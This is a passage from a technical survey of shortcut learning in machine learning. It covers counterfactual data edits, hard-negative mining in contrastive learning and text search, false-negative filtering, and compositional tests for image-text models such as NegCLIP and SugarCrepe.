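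| Edit | Sentence | Entity types | Relation | Role for "architect" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | The library was designed by Maria Lopez. | Building, person | Architect | Ordinary example |
| Change the label, keep the cue | The library was named after Maria Lopez. | Building, person | Named after | Hard negative |
| Change the cue, keep the label | The library was designed by Lopez & Partners. | Building, company | Architect | Hard positive |

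The hard negative penalizes a model for treating the types as sufficient for the label, and the hard positive for treating them as necessary. Editing can't always produce a hard positive. Every true "child" sentence connects two people, so changing those types would also change the label.

### Early experiments with human editors

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to reverse the sentiment of movie reviews without making unnecessary changes. One worker changed the "worst" scene in a sports movie to the "wildest" and the rating from 3 stars to 8. The table shows the accuracy of BERT and of a Bi-LSTM (an older kind of network) trained from scratch.

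| Training reviews | Bi-LSTM, original reviews | Bi-LSTM, edited reviews | BERT, original reviews | BERT, edited reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 79.3% | 55.7% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 3,400 original | 80.4% | 59.6% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| 1,700 original and 1,700 edited | 81.5% | 92.0% | 88.5% | 95.1% |

The edits work by breaking correlations that the workers never had to think about. "Horror" was more common in negative reviews, but workers had no reason to remove it when they made a review positive. Each review containing "horror" therefore gained a twin with the opposite label, which makes

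P(positive | "horror") = 1/2

Simple word-counting classifiers gave weight to "horror" and "romantic" when trained on either set alone, but not when trained on both.

The same pool of workers wrote the edited training and test reviews, so some of the gain may come from learning the workers' writing habits. BERT could tell edited reviews from originals 77% of the time. But compared with training on the same number of original reviews, training with edited ones also raised BERT's accuracy on reviews from other sources, from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp.

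Results were more mixed for *natural language inference*, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it, or does neither. Replacing some of BERT's 8,300 training pairs with edited ones raised its accuracy on pairs with edited premises from 44.6% to 64.6%, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary pairs from 77.8% to 73.5%. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) found that, on text from other sources, edited pairs helped no more than a similar number of unedited ones.

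*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) offers an explanation. Suppose a premise describes a woman whose two children are eating pizza, and an editor creates a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking" in the hypothesis. The phrase "two children" now appears with both labels, just as "horror" did. If editors change only verbs, a model learns to ignore numbers, although changing "two" to "three" would also create a contradiction. The edits therefore suppress the genuine cues that editors leave unchanged, along with the misleading ones.

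To test this, Joshi and He trained RoBERTa on sets of 1,400 examples, each with only one kind of edit, and measured its accuracy on several kinds:

| Training data | Replaced words | Inserted words | Changed quantities | Changed negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 75.2% | 74.9% | 74.4% | 69.3% |
| Replaced words | 79.7% | 68.6% | 69.9% | 66.0% |
| Inserted words | 67.8% | 79.3% | 66.3% | 55.0% |

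Training on one kind of edit improved accuracy on that kind but lowered it on the others. Including more kinds of edits in the same number of examples improved accuracy on text from other sources. Even so, training on the full range of human edits beat training on unedited data only when the training set had fewer than about 2,000 examples. In one comparison, RoBERTa scored 70.0% with edits and 73.8% without.

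The edits also strengthened an existing shortcut. Hypotheses containing words like "not" were contradictions even more often in the edited data than in the original. On a test where such words are misleading, accuracy was 49.6% with edits and 57.5% without.

### Language models as editors

Human edits were also slow, at four to five minutes each, and newer methods use language models instead. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) first finds the two-word phrases most strongly associated with a label. A language model then edits the premise so that the same phrase appears with a different label, and several other models check the result. *CoBA* (2025) breaks a text into statements of who did what to whom, changes some of them, and has a language model write a new text from the result. It is designed to counter several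 biases at once, but its results suggest that data generated to correct one model may not help another.

Editors like these could supply the hard negatives that reversed classes lack. A language model could rewrite a "director" sentence as a "screenwriter" sentence before "screenwriter" appears as a class. Someone would still have to know that "director" needs a contrasting example with the same entity types.

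### Finding the cue automatically

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) automate the search for cues. They show a language model small batches of training examples without their labels and ask it to propose surface patterns. For each pattern, the language model also writes a line of code that returns true or false, so that every example can be checked automatically. One test checks whether a premise and hypothesis share more than two words.

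On MNLI, a natural language inference dataset, the language model proposed 625 patterns. Removing duplicates and faulty code left 172. Ravuru and Srivastava discarded the patterns whose association with a label didn't hold in a second part of the data, then kept the ten that scored best.

A pattern can predict the label without the classifier using it, so the next step tests the classifier. A language model edits examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label, which makes them hard positives. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks that the label still holds. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls significantly, the classifier relies on the pattern. These are five of the ten:

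| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Drop in probability | Classifiers that rely on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Follows | 3.49 | 15.0 points | BERT, RoBERTa |
| Hypothesis more than 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neither | 3.26 | 11.1 points | BERT, RoBERTa |
| Negation in the hypothesis | Contradicts | 2.86 | 7.9 points | BERT, RoBERTa |
| "There", "is", "are" or "was" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradicts | 5.39 | 6.8 points | BERT |
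| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradicts | 10.01 | 7.4 points | Neither |

The odds ratio is the odds of the label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent. BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six.

Ravuru and Srivastava take the last row as evidence that a classifier doesn't necessarily use a strong association in the data. That is true in general, but the pattern in that row is a weak example. Removing it lowered the probability more than removing the pattern in the row above, which passed the test for BERT. It also occurs in only about 1% of contradictions, so it may have failed because there were too few examples.

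The test found no reliance on any of 13 patterns in two sentiment datasets. Each pattern was a list of words such as "excellent" or "stupid". Ravuru and Srivastava expected this result because such words express the sentiment itself. But the classifiers may still have used these words. An edit that removes "excellent" and keeps the review positive has to leave or add other praise, which would keep the prediction the same.

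Ravuru and Srivastava also used the patterns to correct the classifiers. They grouped training examples by pattern and label, then used the groups to reduce the patterns' influence. On HANS, a test built to expose reliance on shared words, the best method raised BERT's accuracy from 52.4% to 65.0%. The second task was detecting toxic comments, where classifiers are often less accurate on comments that mention particular religions, races or other identities. Retraining BERT's final layer on balanced groups raised accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%. Earlier researchers had reached 70.1% with hand-labeled groups.

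UNMASK can find only cues that someone could write as code. When several patterns occur together, the editor removes them together, which can exaggerate the effect of each. UNMASK could also miss the shortcut in the "child" task, "both entities are people", which covers every "child" sentence. An optional filter discards any pattern that covers nearly all of a label's examples, because such a pattern may be part of the label's definition. Without the filter, this pattern would reach the editing stage, but no edit could remove it and keep the "child" label true.

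### Editing at prediction time

Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, leave the model as it is and edit its input. If the shortcut is the gender of the person in a biography, an editor writes one version about a woman and one about a man. The model answers both, and the final answer is a weighted average:

answer(x) = Σ_s w_s(x) · model(x with the cue set to s)

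Suppose the model, which has to distinguish paralegals from attorneys, gives a 75% probability of "paralegal" for the version of a biography about a woman and 25% for the version about a man. Averaging the two probabilities with equal weights gives 50%, whichever gender the original biography mentioned.

Matton and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, the best predictor unaffected by changes in the link between cue and label is always an average of this form. The main ones are that the editor changes only the cue, that the model has learned the training probabilities correctly, and that, among examples with the same label, the cue is unrelated to the rest of the text. The best weight for each version is the probability, in the training data, that a text with the same relevant content has that version's cue value.

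The model's answers don't reveal those weights. Two different training sets could both have produced the 75% and 25% above:

| Women among paralegals | Women among attorneys | Best weight for the version about a woman | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 25% | 0.50 | 50% |
| 90% | 50% | 0.75 | 62.5% |

The gap between the model's two answers depends on the strength of the link between gender and occupation, which is the same in both training sets. The best answer also depends on how common women were in each occupation.

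Equal weights still rank examples in the best possible order because changing the cue shifts the model's log-odds by the same amount for every example, but the probabilities can be wrong. Matton and colleagues also tried weighting each version by the probability the language model assigns to its text. This can recover the best weights if the model has learned how common such texts were in training. Their full method runs three checks that need no labels and uses equal weights if any check fails.

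They tested it on six language models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters. One task was to judge solutions to math problems, and the shortcut was an added opinion. In training, "I think this solution is incorrect" accompanied 95% of the incorrect solutions and 5% of the correct ones, and in the test these percentages were swapped. The other task was the one with paralegals and attorneys. The table shows AUROC, which measures how well the models ranked one class above the other and is 0.5 for random guessing.

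| Task | What the model learned to predict | No edits | Edited and averaged | Retrained on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | Text and label | 0.062 | 0.725 | 0.688 |
| Math | Label only | 0.077 | 0.676 | 0.791 |
| Occupation | Text and label | 0.271 | 0.930 | 0.938 |
| Occupation | Label only | 0.378 | 0.945 | 0.945 |

On occupations, the method roughly matched retraining. On math, it did better than retraining in one setting and clearly worse in the other. Matton and colleagues suggest that it can beat retraining because the text-based weights also contain some information about the label. The method's probabilities were usually less accurate than those of the retrained models, even where its rankings were equally good.

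Removing a cue lowers scores when the cue still works. When opinion and correctness were linked as they were in training, the unedited math models scored 0.961, while the edited version stayed at 0.725.

The occupation results also depend on careful editing. Claude Opus changed the names, pronouns and other signs of gender, Claude Sonnet reviewed the edits, and automatic checks removed more failures. The test set included only paralegal biographies that the editor could rewrite for both genders, so the results may be too optimistic for harder texts. Averaging also cannot supply a distinction that the model never learned. For example, if a model has learned "mother" only as a relation between two people, editing its input will not teach it what a mother is.

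### Removing the parts of an image that decide the answer

*Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (Chen, Chen et al., 2025) applies a related idea to images without requiring the cue to be named in advance. A network might recognize a swan by its head alone, although its neck and wings are also good evidence. During training, the method picks a wrong class to which the network assigns a high probability and searches for the image regions whose removal most favors that class. It replaces these regions with a mixture of blurred detail and average color. The network then trains on the edited image as a hard positive, with the original label, but only if it still classifies the image correctly and by a smaller margin than before.

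| Network | ImageNet-1k | Art and cartoons (ImageNet-R) | Sketches (ImageNet-S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 71.4% → 77.1% | 31.6% → 49.7% | 33.9% → 38.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.0% → 81.5% | 37.1% → 40.8% | 25.1% → 26.7% |
| ResNet-101 | 79.0% → 78.9% | 36.8% → 38.4% | 25.7% → 26.8% |

CLIP gained the most, although its encoder was frozen and only the linear classifier on top changed. The encoder must already have represented the extra evidence, which agrees with the earlier finding that pretrained networks often keep cues their classifiers don't use.

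Most of CLIP's improvement on art and cartoons came from how the method filled the regions. Choosing regions by their effect on the competing class raised accuracy from 31.6% to 34.8%, and the mixed filling raised it further to 49.7%. Chen and colleagues did not try the same filling on randomly chosen regions, so it is unclear how much the choice of regions matters. The method increased training time by about half and did not locate the decisive regions well in low-resolution images.

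### What each method needs

| Method | Named cue | Labels | Access to the model | Editor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human edits (Kaushik and colleagues) | No | Yes | Training | People |
| UNMASK | No, but code must be able to detect it | Yes | Predictions to find shortcuts, training to correct them | Language model |
| Edits at prediction time (Matton and colleagues) | Yes, with all its possible values | No | Predictions, plus text probabilities for the text-based weights | Language model, or fixed rules for simple cues |
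| Image regions (Chen and colleagues) | No | Yes | Training | Automatic blurring and filling |

Matton and colleagues' method is the only one that works without labels or retraining, so it suits someone who uses a model but can't change it. But that person must already know what the shortcut is.

The harm from a faulty edit depends on whether the edit was meant to preserve the label or change it. Ravuru and Srivastava checked 100 of UNMASK's accepted edits and found that six had changed the label they were supposed to preserve. Training on such an edit as a hard positive would teach a model to accept something outside the category. The opposite error occurs when an edit should change the label but doesn't. For example, an editor might replace "designed by" with "built to plans by" and label the result as a different relation. The sentence still names the architect, so the model trains on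 a false negative.

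## Hard negatives in contrastive learning

A training procedure can also select hard negatives from existing data. Contrastive learning suits this because it needs no class labels, only an example called the *anchor*, a *positive* that matches it, and some *negatives* that don't. For images, the positive is usually another copy of the anchor, cropped and recolored differently, and the negatives are other images. In text search, the anchor is a query, the positive is a passage that answers it, and the negatives are other passages.

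### The InfoNCE loss

Most contrastive methods train an encoder with a loss called *InfoNCE*:

L = −log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ_i exp(s_i/τ)) ]

Here s⁺ is the cosine similarity between the representations of the anchor and the positive, and s_i is the similarity between the anchor and negative i. This is the classification loss from earlier with candidates in place of classes, so the model has to pick the positive out of the candidates. The *temperature* τ controls how much small differences in similarity matter. As in an ordinary classifier, the gradient on a wrong answer is proportional to its probability p_i:

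∂L/∂s_i = p_i/τ

Suppose the temperature is 0.1 and the anchor has one hard negative and one easy one:

| Candidate | Similarity | exp(s/τ) | Probability | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.9 | 8,103 | 0.7309 | −2.69 |
| Hard negative | 0.8 | 2,981 | 0.2689 | 2.69 |
| Easy negative | 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.0002 | 0.002 |

The hard negative receives 99.9% of the gradient on the negatives, about 1,100 times as much as the easy one. At a temperature of 0.5, it would receive only about four times as much.

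Without the hard negative, the loss in this example drops from 0.31 to 0.0003, which leaves the model little to learn. *LLM2IR* (2026) reports an extreme case in text search, where the training loss fell to 0 after the first batch. The positives were pieces cut at random from the same text, so the model may have matched them by their overlapping words. Using negatives that shared keywords with the anchor made the task harder.

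### Choosing harder negatives

Most randomly chosen negatives are easy. Robinson, Chuang and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples*, favor the ones that the encoder currently places near the anchor:

q(x⁻) ∝ exp(β · s(x, x⁻)/τ) · p(x⁻)

Here p is the ordinary sampling distribution and β is the *hardness parameter*. With β = 0, every negative is as likely as it is under p. With β = 1 and a temperature of 0.1, a negative with a similarity of 0.8 is 2.7 times as likely as one with 0.7, and with β = 2 it is 7.4 times as likely. In practice, the method draws a random batch and gives the harder negatives more weight, which adds no computational overhead.

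Without labels, some of these negatives will belong to the anchor's own class. The method therefore estimates how much such false negatives add to the loss and subtracts it. If π is the share of images that belong to the anchor's class, then

average over true negatives = (average over all − π · average over same-class images) / (1 − π)

where each average is of exp(s/τ) under the weighting above. With ten equally common classes, π is 0.1. If the average is 5 over all images and 20 over same-class ones, the corrected value is (5 − 2)/0.9 = 3.3. The correction is approximate because altered copies of the anchor have to stand in for other images of its class. It also uses the share of same-class images in the whole dataset, although their share among the hard negatives is higher.

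Robinson and colleagues compared this method with SimCLR, a standard method that uses random negatives, by training a linear classifier on each method's representations. Accuracy rose by 7.3 points on STL-10 and 3 points on CIFAR-100, two sets of small photographs. On STL-10, the new method needed only 60 passes through the data to match the accuracy SimCLR reached after 400. On CIFAR-10, a small gain disappeared when there were more negatives per image.

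A larger β did not always help. But when the researchers used labels to choose positives from the anchor's class, which also makes the correction more accurate, accuracy rose with β and then leveled off. This suggests that a large β does harm mostly because of false negatives.

### The hardest 5% and the hardest 0.1%

In *Are all negatives created equal in contrastive instance discrimination?*, Cai, Frankle and colleagues (2020) measured how much negatives of different difficulty contribute to learning. They trained networks on ImageNet with MoCo v2, which draws its negatives from a long queue of recent images. For each anchor, they ranked the negatives by similarity to the anchor and removed some.

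Training on only the hardest 5% of negatives gave an accuracy within 0.7 points of training on all of them. Training on only the next 5% lowered accuracy by 15 points, and training on only the 5% after that lowered it by 47. Training on the easiest 95% came within about 5 points of full accuracy, but adding them to the hardest 5% improved accuracy by almost nothing. This is roughly what we would expect from the gradients in the example above.

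The very hardest negatives were a different matter:

| Negatives removed | Accuracy at temperature 0.07 | Accuracy at temperature 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.8% | 67.5% |
| Hardest 0.1% | 66.3% | 67.6% |
| Hardest 0.1%, same class as the anchor only | 66.4% | 67.7% |
| Hardest 0.1%, other classes only | 63.7% | 67.4% |
| All from the anchor's class | 66.6% | 68.1% |

Removing the hardest 0.1% of negatives helped because many were false negatives. The hardest negatives from other classes were useful, at least at the lower temperature, where removing them lowered performance by about a point. The drop was much smaller at a temperature of 0.2, the method's default, probably because a higher temperature gives the hardest negatives less influence.

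### Hard negatives change which features a model learns

Even without false negatives, hard negatives can have a cost. Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, first asked whether minimizing InfoNCE forces an encoder to represent every useful feature. They proved that it doesn't. With an unlimited number of negatives, and after subtracting a constant, the loss becomes

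L = (1/2τ) · E‖f(x) − f(x⁺)‖² + E log E exp(f(x⁺) · f(x⁻)/τ)

where f(x) is the representation of x, a point on a sphere. The first term is lowest when matching inputs land on the same point. The second is lowest when different inputs spread evenly over the sphere.

Suppose each image has a color and a shape, and the values of each are spread evenly over such a sphere. An encoder that copies only the color minimizes both terms, and so does one that copies only the shape. An encoder can therefore minimize the loss with or without any given feature. Real features are usually coarser. With only ten colors, about a tenth of the negatives would share the anchor's color, and the encoder would need another feature to tell those negatives from the anchor.

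Robinson and colleagues trained 33 encoders with different settings on artificial images that combined ten colors, ten shapes and ten textures. They then measured how well a linear probe could decode each feature. Encoders with a lower loss tended to represent color better but shape and texture worse. In a second dataset, which placed handwritten digits over photographs, a lower loss was associated with better recognition of the digits and worse recognition of the photographed objects. This pattern resembles the simplicity bias of ordinary classifiers.

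They then varied the difficulty of the task by changing the temperature or β. When the negatives were mostly easy, the encoders represented color well but shape and texture poorly. When the hard negatives had more influence, the encoders moved away from the shortcut and represented shape and texture better, but they represented color worse.

### Why a shared feature disappears

A second theorem explains the trade-off. It shows that if the anchor, the positive and all the negatives in each comparison have the same value of a feature, every encoder that minimizes the loss suppresses that feature. Suppose the feature is color, which can differ from one comparison to the next. The encoder never has to separate a red image from a blue one, but it does have to tell red images apart from one another, and likewise blue ones. To minimize the loss, it should therefore spread the images of each color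 over the whole sphere. Red and blue images then cover the sphere in the same way, so an image's color can't be inferred from its position.

Hard-negative sampling concentrates training on the negatives that are hardest for the encoder to distinguish from the anchor. If the encoder relies on color, these are mostly negatives with the anchor's color. Training on them rewards the encoder for learning shape and texture, but it also removes much of the benefit of retaining color information.

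*Implicit feature modification*, the remedy that Robinson and colleagues propose, tries to add new features without removing the old ones. It shifts the representations to make the positive less similar to the anchor and every negative more similar, by an amount ε:

L_ε = −log [ exp((s⁺ − ε)/τ) / (exp((s⁺ − ε)/τ) + Σ_i exp((s_i + ε)/τ)) ]

The shift weakens the features the encoder currently uses to separate the positive from the negatives, so the encoder can lower the loss by learning other differences. Training minimizes the average of this loss and the ordinary one, which still rewards the original features. In the earlier example, an ε of 0.1 swaps the similarities of the positive and the hard negative, which raises the loss from 0.31 to 1.31.

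The shift is the same for all the negatives, so the hard one still counts about 1,100 times as much as the easy one. Lowering the temperature would increase that ratio. Keeping the ratio unchanged may partly explain why the method avoids the trade-off, since it makes the task harder without concentrating it further on negatives that share a feature.

On the artificial images, the method improved the decoding of color, shape and texture together at all three temperatures tested. The gains on real images were smaller. Accuracy on a 100-class subset of ImageNet rose from 80.4% to 81.1% at best. On lung scans, the representations explained 61.5% of the variation in one measure of breathing capacity, up from 56.6%, but results for several other outcomes barely changed.

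### What this could mean for entity types

Suppose someone trains a relation extractor contrastively and, to stop it relying on entity types, chooses only negatives with the same types as the original sentence. They contrast "mother" sentences only with "spouse", "child" and other relations between two people, and "architect" sentences only with other relations between a building and a person. Entity types then never help the model tell a sentence from its negatives, so it could place "mother" and "architect" sentences in the same region without raising the loss, and lose useful evidence. Doersch and colleagues' network, which was trained only on episodes of similar classes and apparently confused beetles with cars, may have had the same problem.

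The theorem doesn't apply exactly, because it assumes that features vary independently, whereas a relation largely determines its entity types. A pretrained model also starts with information about types and might lose it slowly. None of these experiments tested entity types, so this is a risk to check for, not an established result.

One precaution is to mix in negatives of other types. If the model began to discard types, "architect" sentences would become more similar to "mother" sentences, and the gradients from those negatives would grow. But this may not be enough if the hard negatives have too much influence. Emphasizing hard negatives weakened the representation of color in the artificial images even though the batches contained every color.

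### Negatives that share only the unwanted cue

Another way to discourage a shortcut is to build a negative that has the unwanted cue and little else. Ge, Mishra and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Contrastive Learning Using Negative Samples with Diminished Semantics*, cut random patches from the anchor image and tiled them into a new image. A tiled picture of a dog keeps the dog's colors and fur but no longer shows a recognizable dog. The loss has an extra term for this negative, exp(α·s/τ), where s is its similarity to the anchor and a larger α penalizes that similarity more strongly.

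They tested this on the color shortcut. Contrastive methods normally randomly change each copy's colors, because otherwise a network can match two copies of an image by color alone. Without that step, MoCo v2 scored 70.44% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Adding the tiled negatives raised the score to 76.42%, close to the 77.9% it reached with random color changes in the main experiments.

The tiled images have straight seams, so a network could reject them without learning anything about dogs. Ge and colleagues varied the patch size to make this harder, and the gain in accuracy suggests that the network learned something more useful than how to spot seams.

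Pushing the method further had the cost that the theorem would suggest. These results are with random color changes restored:

| Training | Ordinary photographs | Sketches |
|---|---|---|
| No tiled negatives | 77.9% | 28.2% |
| Tiled negatives, α = 2 | 79.4% | 31.8% |
| Tiled negatives, α = 3 | 75.6% | 34.0% |

Sketches have little of the original image's texture, so a network that relies on shape does better on them. But texture helps to identify dog breeds. With α = 3, accuracy on breeds fell from 72.9% to 67.6%, though the network still recognized the animal as a dog about 98% of the time.

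### Mining hard negatives for text search

Text search is now one of the main uses of hard negatives. The encoder represents queries and passages separately, and the system returns the passages closest to the query. Developers usually *mine* hard negatives by running an existing search system on each training query and taking high-ranked passages that nobody has labeled as correct.

The first search can match keywords or compare representations. A slower model called a *reranker* often then rescores the results, processing the query and each passage together. *Pointing the Way, Hiding the Destination* (2026) retrieves 512 passages per query by keywords, reranks them, and samples three negatives from the five highest-ranked passages not labeled relevant. Using more hard negatives per query made performance worse. *Reasoning Quality Matters* (2026) searches with one language model and rescores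 with a larger one.

Negatives that were hard at the start of training may become easy later. *Conan-Embedding-v2* (2025) therefore checks their similarity to the query during training and replaces any that have become easy.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared several sources of negatives on four search benchmarks in *When Hard Negatives Hurt*. They also tried negatives written by a language model, which can cover mistakes that no existing passage illustrates. The table shows average recall, which is the share of relevant passages that appear in the top ten results, and average nDCG@10, which also rewards placing them near the top.

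| Negatives per query | nDCG@10 | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 15 random | 62.81 | 72.72 |
| 15 mined | 64.65 | 71.70 |
| 3 written | 1.71 | 2.32 |
| 15 mined and 3 written | 63.05 | 70.25 |
| 15 mined and 3 written, with their corrections | 66.55 | 74.09 |

Mining hard negatives improved the ranking but slightly lowered recall. False negatives could explain the lower recall, since training on them pushes relevant passages away from the query, but the experiment didn't test this.

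The written negatives failed because the model learned a new shortcut, recognizing generated text instead of judging whether a passage answered the query. Early in training, a written negative had about a third more influence on the loss than a mined one. Later it had less than half a percent of a mined negative's influence, but its gradients were still large enough to interfere with learning.

Zhang and colleagues made two corrections. First, a language model lists what a passage must contain to answer the query, then writes a passage that fails just one of those requirements, much like Winston's near misses, while imitating the style of real passages. Second, an extra loss term keeps the similarity scores from revealing which negatives are generated. Together, the two corrections raised nDCG@10 on TriviaQA from 56.75 with mined negatives alone to 59.02. With only the first correction it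 was 57.61, and with only the second it was 57.11.

### Finding the false negatives

A mined passage is treated as a negative only because nobody labeled it as a positive. Annotators see few of the passages in a large collection, so a hard negative can in fact answer the query. *ARHN* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a query about when the United States adopted the Pledge of Allegiance, where one hard negative stated that Congress officially recognized the pledge on June 22, 1942.

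A common filter compares each candidate's score with that of the known positive. *NV-Embed* (2024) and *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026) both keep only candidates that score below 95% of the positive's score. If the positive scores 0.80, the filter discards anything at or above 0.76. *MoganColBERT-TR* (2026), a Turkish search model, combines three other rules. It skips the ten highest-ranked candidates, passages from the same document as the positive, and anything with a similarity above 0.95.

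Such filters can also discard the best hard negatives. *HELEA* (2026) describes a system that matches records of the same entity across databases. Its retriever scored different entities with the same name nearly as high as true matches. The system separated them better once a language model also compared the facts recorded about them. A 95% filter based on the retriever's scores would probably remove many of those same-name negatives. If a model scored relations mainly by entity types, a filter based on it could likewise remove "spouse" sentences as false negatives for "mother", although those are the negatives most useful for training it.

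Reading the passages avoids some of this problem. In *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o mini to find hard negatives that answered the query, then used the stronger GPT-4o to check them. In MS MARCO, a large set of web searches with about 25 hard negatives per query, they report false negatives in up to 56% of the training examples, though the counts in their table imply 67%.

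Choi and colleagues have a language model copy out the part of each passage that answers the query, if there is one, and rank these extracts. A negative that ranks above the original positive becomes a positive. One that contains an answer but ranks lower is removed, and the rest stay as negatives. The two papers trained the same encoder, E5, on the same seven datasets and tested it on the same 16 benchmarks:

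| Treatment of suspected false negatives | Average nDCG@10 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.508 |
| Delete every training example that contains one | 0.506 |
| 95% filter | 0.511 |
| Delete only the false negatives found by GPT-4o | 0.511 |
| Relabel those as positives | 0.515 |
| Rank extracts with Qwen3-32B, then relabel or delete | 0.521 |
| The same with Qwen3-8B | 0.501 |

Relabeling worked better than deleting, presumably because it also gives the model new positives. On the seven benchmarks unlike the training data, relabeling with GPT-4o raised the score from 0.425 to 0.445. The smaller Qwen model did more harm than good, probably because it removed many useful hard negatives. Of every ten negatives, it relabeled an average of 3.1 as positives and deleted another 3.9, while the larger one relabeled 1.6 and deleted 2.2.

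Even the better judges agreed only moderately with people. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-4o scored 0.39 and Qwen3-32B scored 0.37, on different samples. In *ARHN*, all 16 E5 scores for relabeling without deletion may have been copied by mistake, because they are identical to the scores Thakur and colleagues published for deleting the false negatives that GPT-4o mini found.

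The filters matter less than how developers fill each batch, at least in one system that searches both text and images. *What Really Works for Universal Multimodal Embeddings?* (2026) removed the system's components one at a time. The score fell from 69.0 to 68.8 without mined hard negatives and to 68.4 without the false-negative filter. It fell furthest, to 67.9, when random batches replaced batches of examples chosen to be hard negatives for one another.

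## Hard-negative captions for image-text models

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from captioned images on the web. One encoder represents the image and another the caption, and training applies the InfoNCE loss in both directions. In a batch of N pairs, the model has to pick each image's caption out of N captions and each caption's image out of N images.

The wrong captions are usually easy negatives. Suppose an image shows a horse eating grass, and the other captions in the batch describe a pizza, a bus and a tennis match. A model can pick the right caption by matching the horse to the word "horse". It never has to distinguish "the horse is eating the grass" from "the grass is eating the horse", which contains the same words. A representation that records which words occur but not their order is a *bag of words*.

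### Training on swapped words

Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, tested how well models match images and captions when all the words in every caption are shuffled. They used COCO and Flickr30k, two collections of captioned photographs. The table shows how often a model's top-ranked caption for an image was correct.

| Model | COCO, original | COCO, shuffled | Flickr30k, original | Flickr30k, shuffled |
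|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 81.4% | 69.0% | 97.2% | 90.2% |
| CLIP | 50.3% | 34.1% | 78.4% | 58.7% |

Yuksekgonul and colleagues call the losses from shuffling marginal, which understates CLIP's loss of a third of its score on COCO. Still, CLIP's remaining score was far above chance, since a random guess among the test's 5,000 images would almost always be wrong. The models could get most of what they needed from the words without their order. Some of the drop may also come from how unusual shuffled text is, rather than from the loss of word order.

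Their remedy, NegCLIP, adds a hard negative for every caption by swapping two of its nouns, adjectives, verb phrases or other parts. "The horse is eating the grass and the zebra is drinking the water" can become "The zebra is eating the grass and the horse is drinking the water". This resembles reversing the head and tail of a relation. The loss for image i becomes

L_i = −log [ exp(s_ii/τ) / (Σ_j exp(s_ij/τ) + Σ_j exp(s′_ij/τ)) ]

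where s_ij is the similarity between image i and caption j, and s′_ij is its similarity to the swapped version of that caption. A bag-of-words model gives a caption and its swapped version the same score, so the correct caption's probability can't exceed 1/2 and the loss can't fall below 0.69. To get lower, the model has to use word order or some other difference between the two captions. NegCLIP also adds similar images to each batch.

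Yuksekgonul and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP this way on COCO and tested it on choosing the right caption from versions with rearranged words:

| Test | Guessing | CLIP | NegCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does what to whom | 50% | 63% | 81% |
| Which object has which attribute | 50% | 62% | 71% |
| Word order, COCO | 20% | 46% | 86% |
| Word order, Flickr30k | 20% | 59% | 91% |

Performance on ordinary image classification and retrieval hardly suffered. (A more detailed table puts CLIP at 59% on the first test and a version fine-tuned without hard negatives at 64%, so most of the gain did come from the negatives.)

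The first test covers 48 relations, and the gains on them were very uneven:

| Relation | CLIP | NegCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Wearing | 47% | 99% |
| Riding | 71% | 98% |
| Eating | 57% | 100% |
| To the left of | 49% | 50% |
| To the right of | 49% | 50% |
| Behind | 56% | 29% |

"Left" and "right" make up 65% of the test questions, so NegCLIP would score only about 68% overall even if it answered every other question correctly. The reported 81% must therefore be an average that weights each relation equally.

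NegCLIP improved most on relations where reversing the caption makes it absurd. A model could reject "the shirt is wearing the man" without using the image. But if a dog is to the left of a tree, "the tree is to the left of the dog" is just as plausible a sentence, and NegCLIP did no better than chance on left and right. These relations may be hard for other reasons too, since none of the other models tested scored above 52% on them.

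### Negatives that the text gives away

In *SugarCrepe*, Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model could find the right caption without the image. They used two text-only models, one that rates how plausible a statement is and one that checks grammar, and each chose the caption it scored higher. On nine of ten existing tests, a text-only model beat the best of 17 versions of CLIP.

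The wrong captions in those tests came from simple rules that replaced, swapped or shuffled words. Some results were nonsense, such as "Olives and grape inside a plate", and others weren't sentences. The same faults make hybrid relation classes easy to reject.

Hsieh and colleagues built a replacement test called SugarCrepe. They first asked ChatGPT to write wrong captions that were sensible and grammatical. People then removed the false negatives, such as a caption that changed "child" to "girl" when the child in the photo was a girl. Finally, the researchers balanced the test so that each text-only model would favor the wrong caption as often as the right one. The final set has 7,512 pairs of captions.

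The text-only models score between 49% and 50% on it, and guessing would score 50%. The balancing step guarantees these scores, so they don't show that the text contains no other clues. Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge that they removed only the two kinds of clue they had identified.

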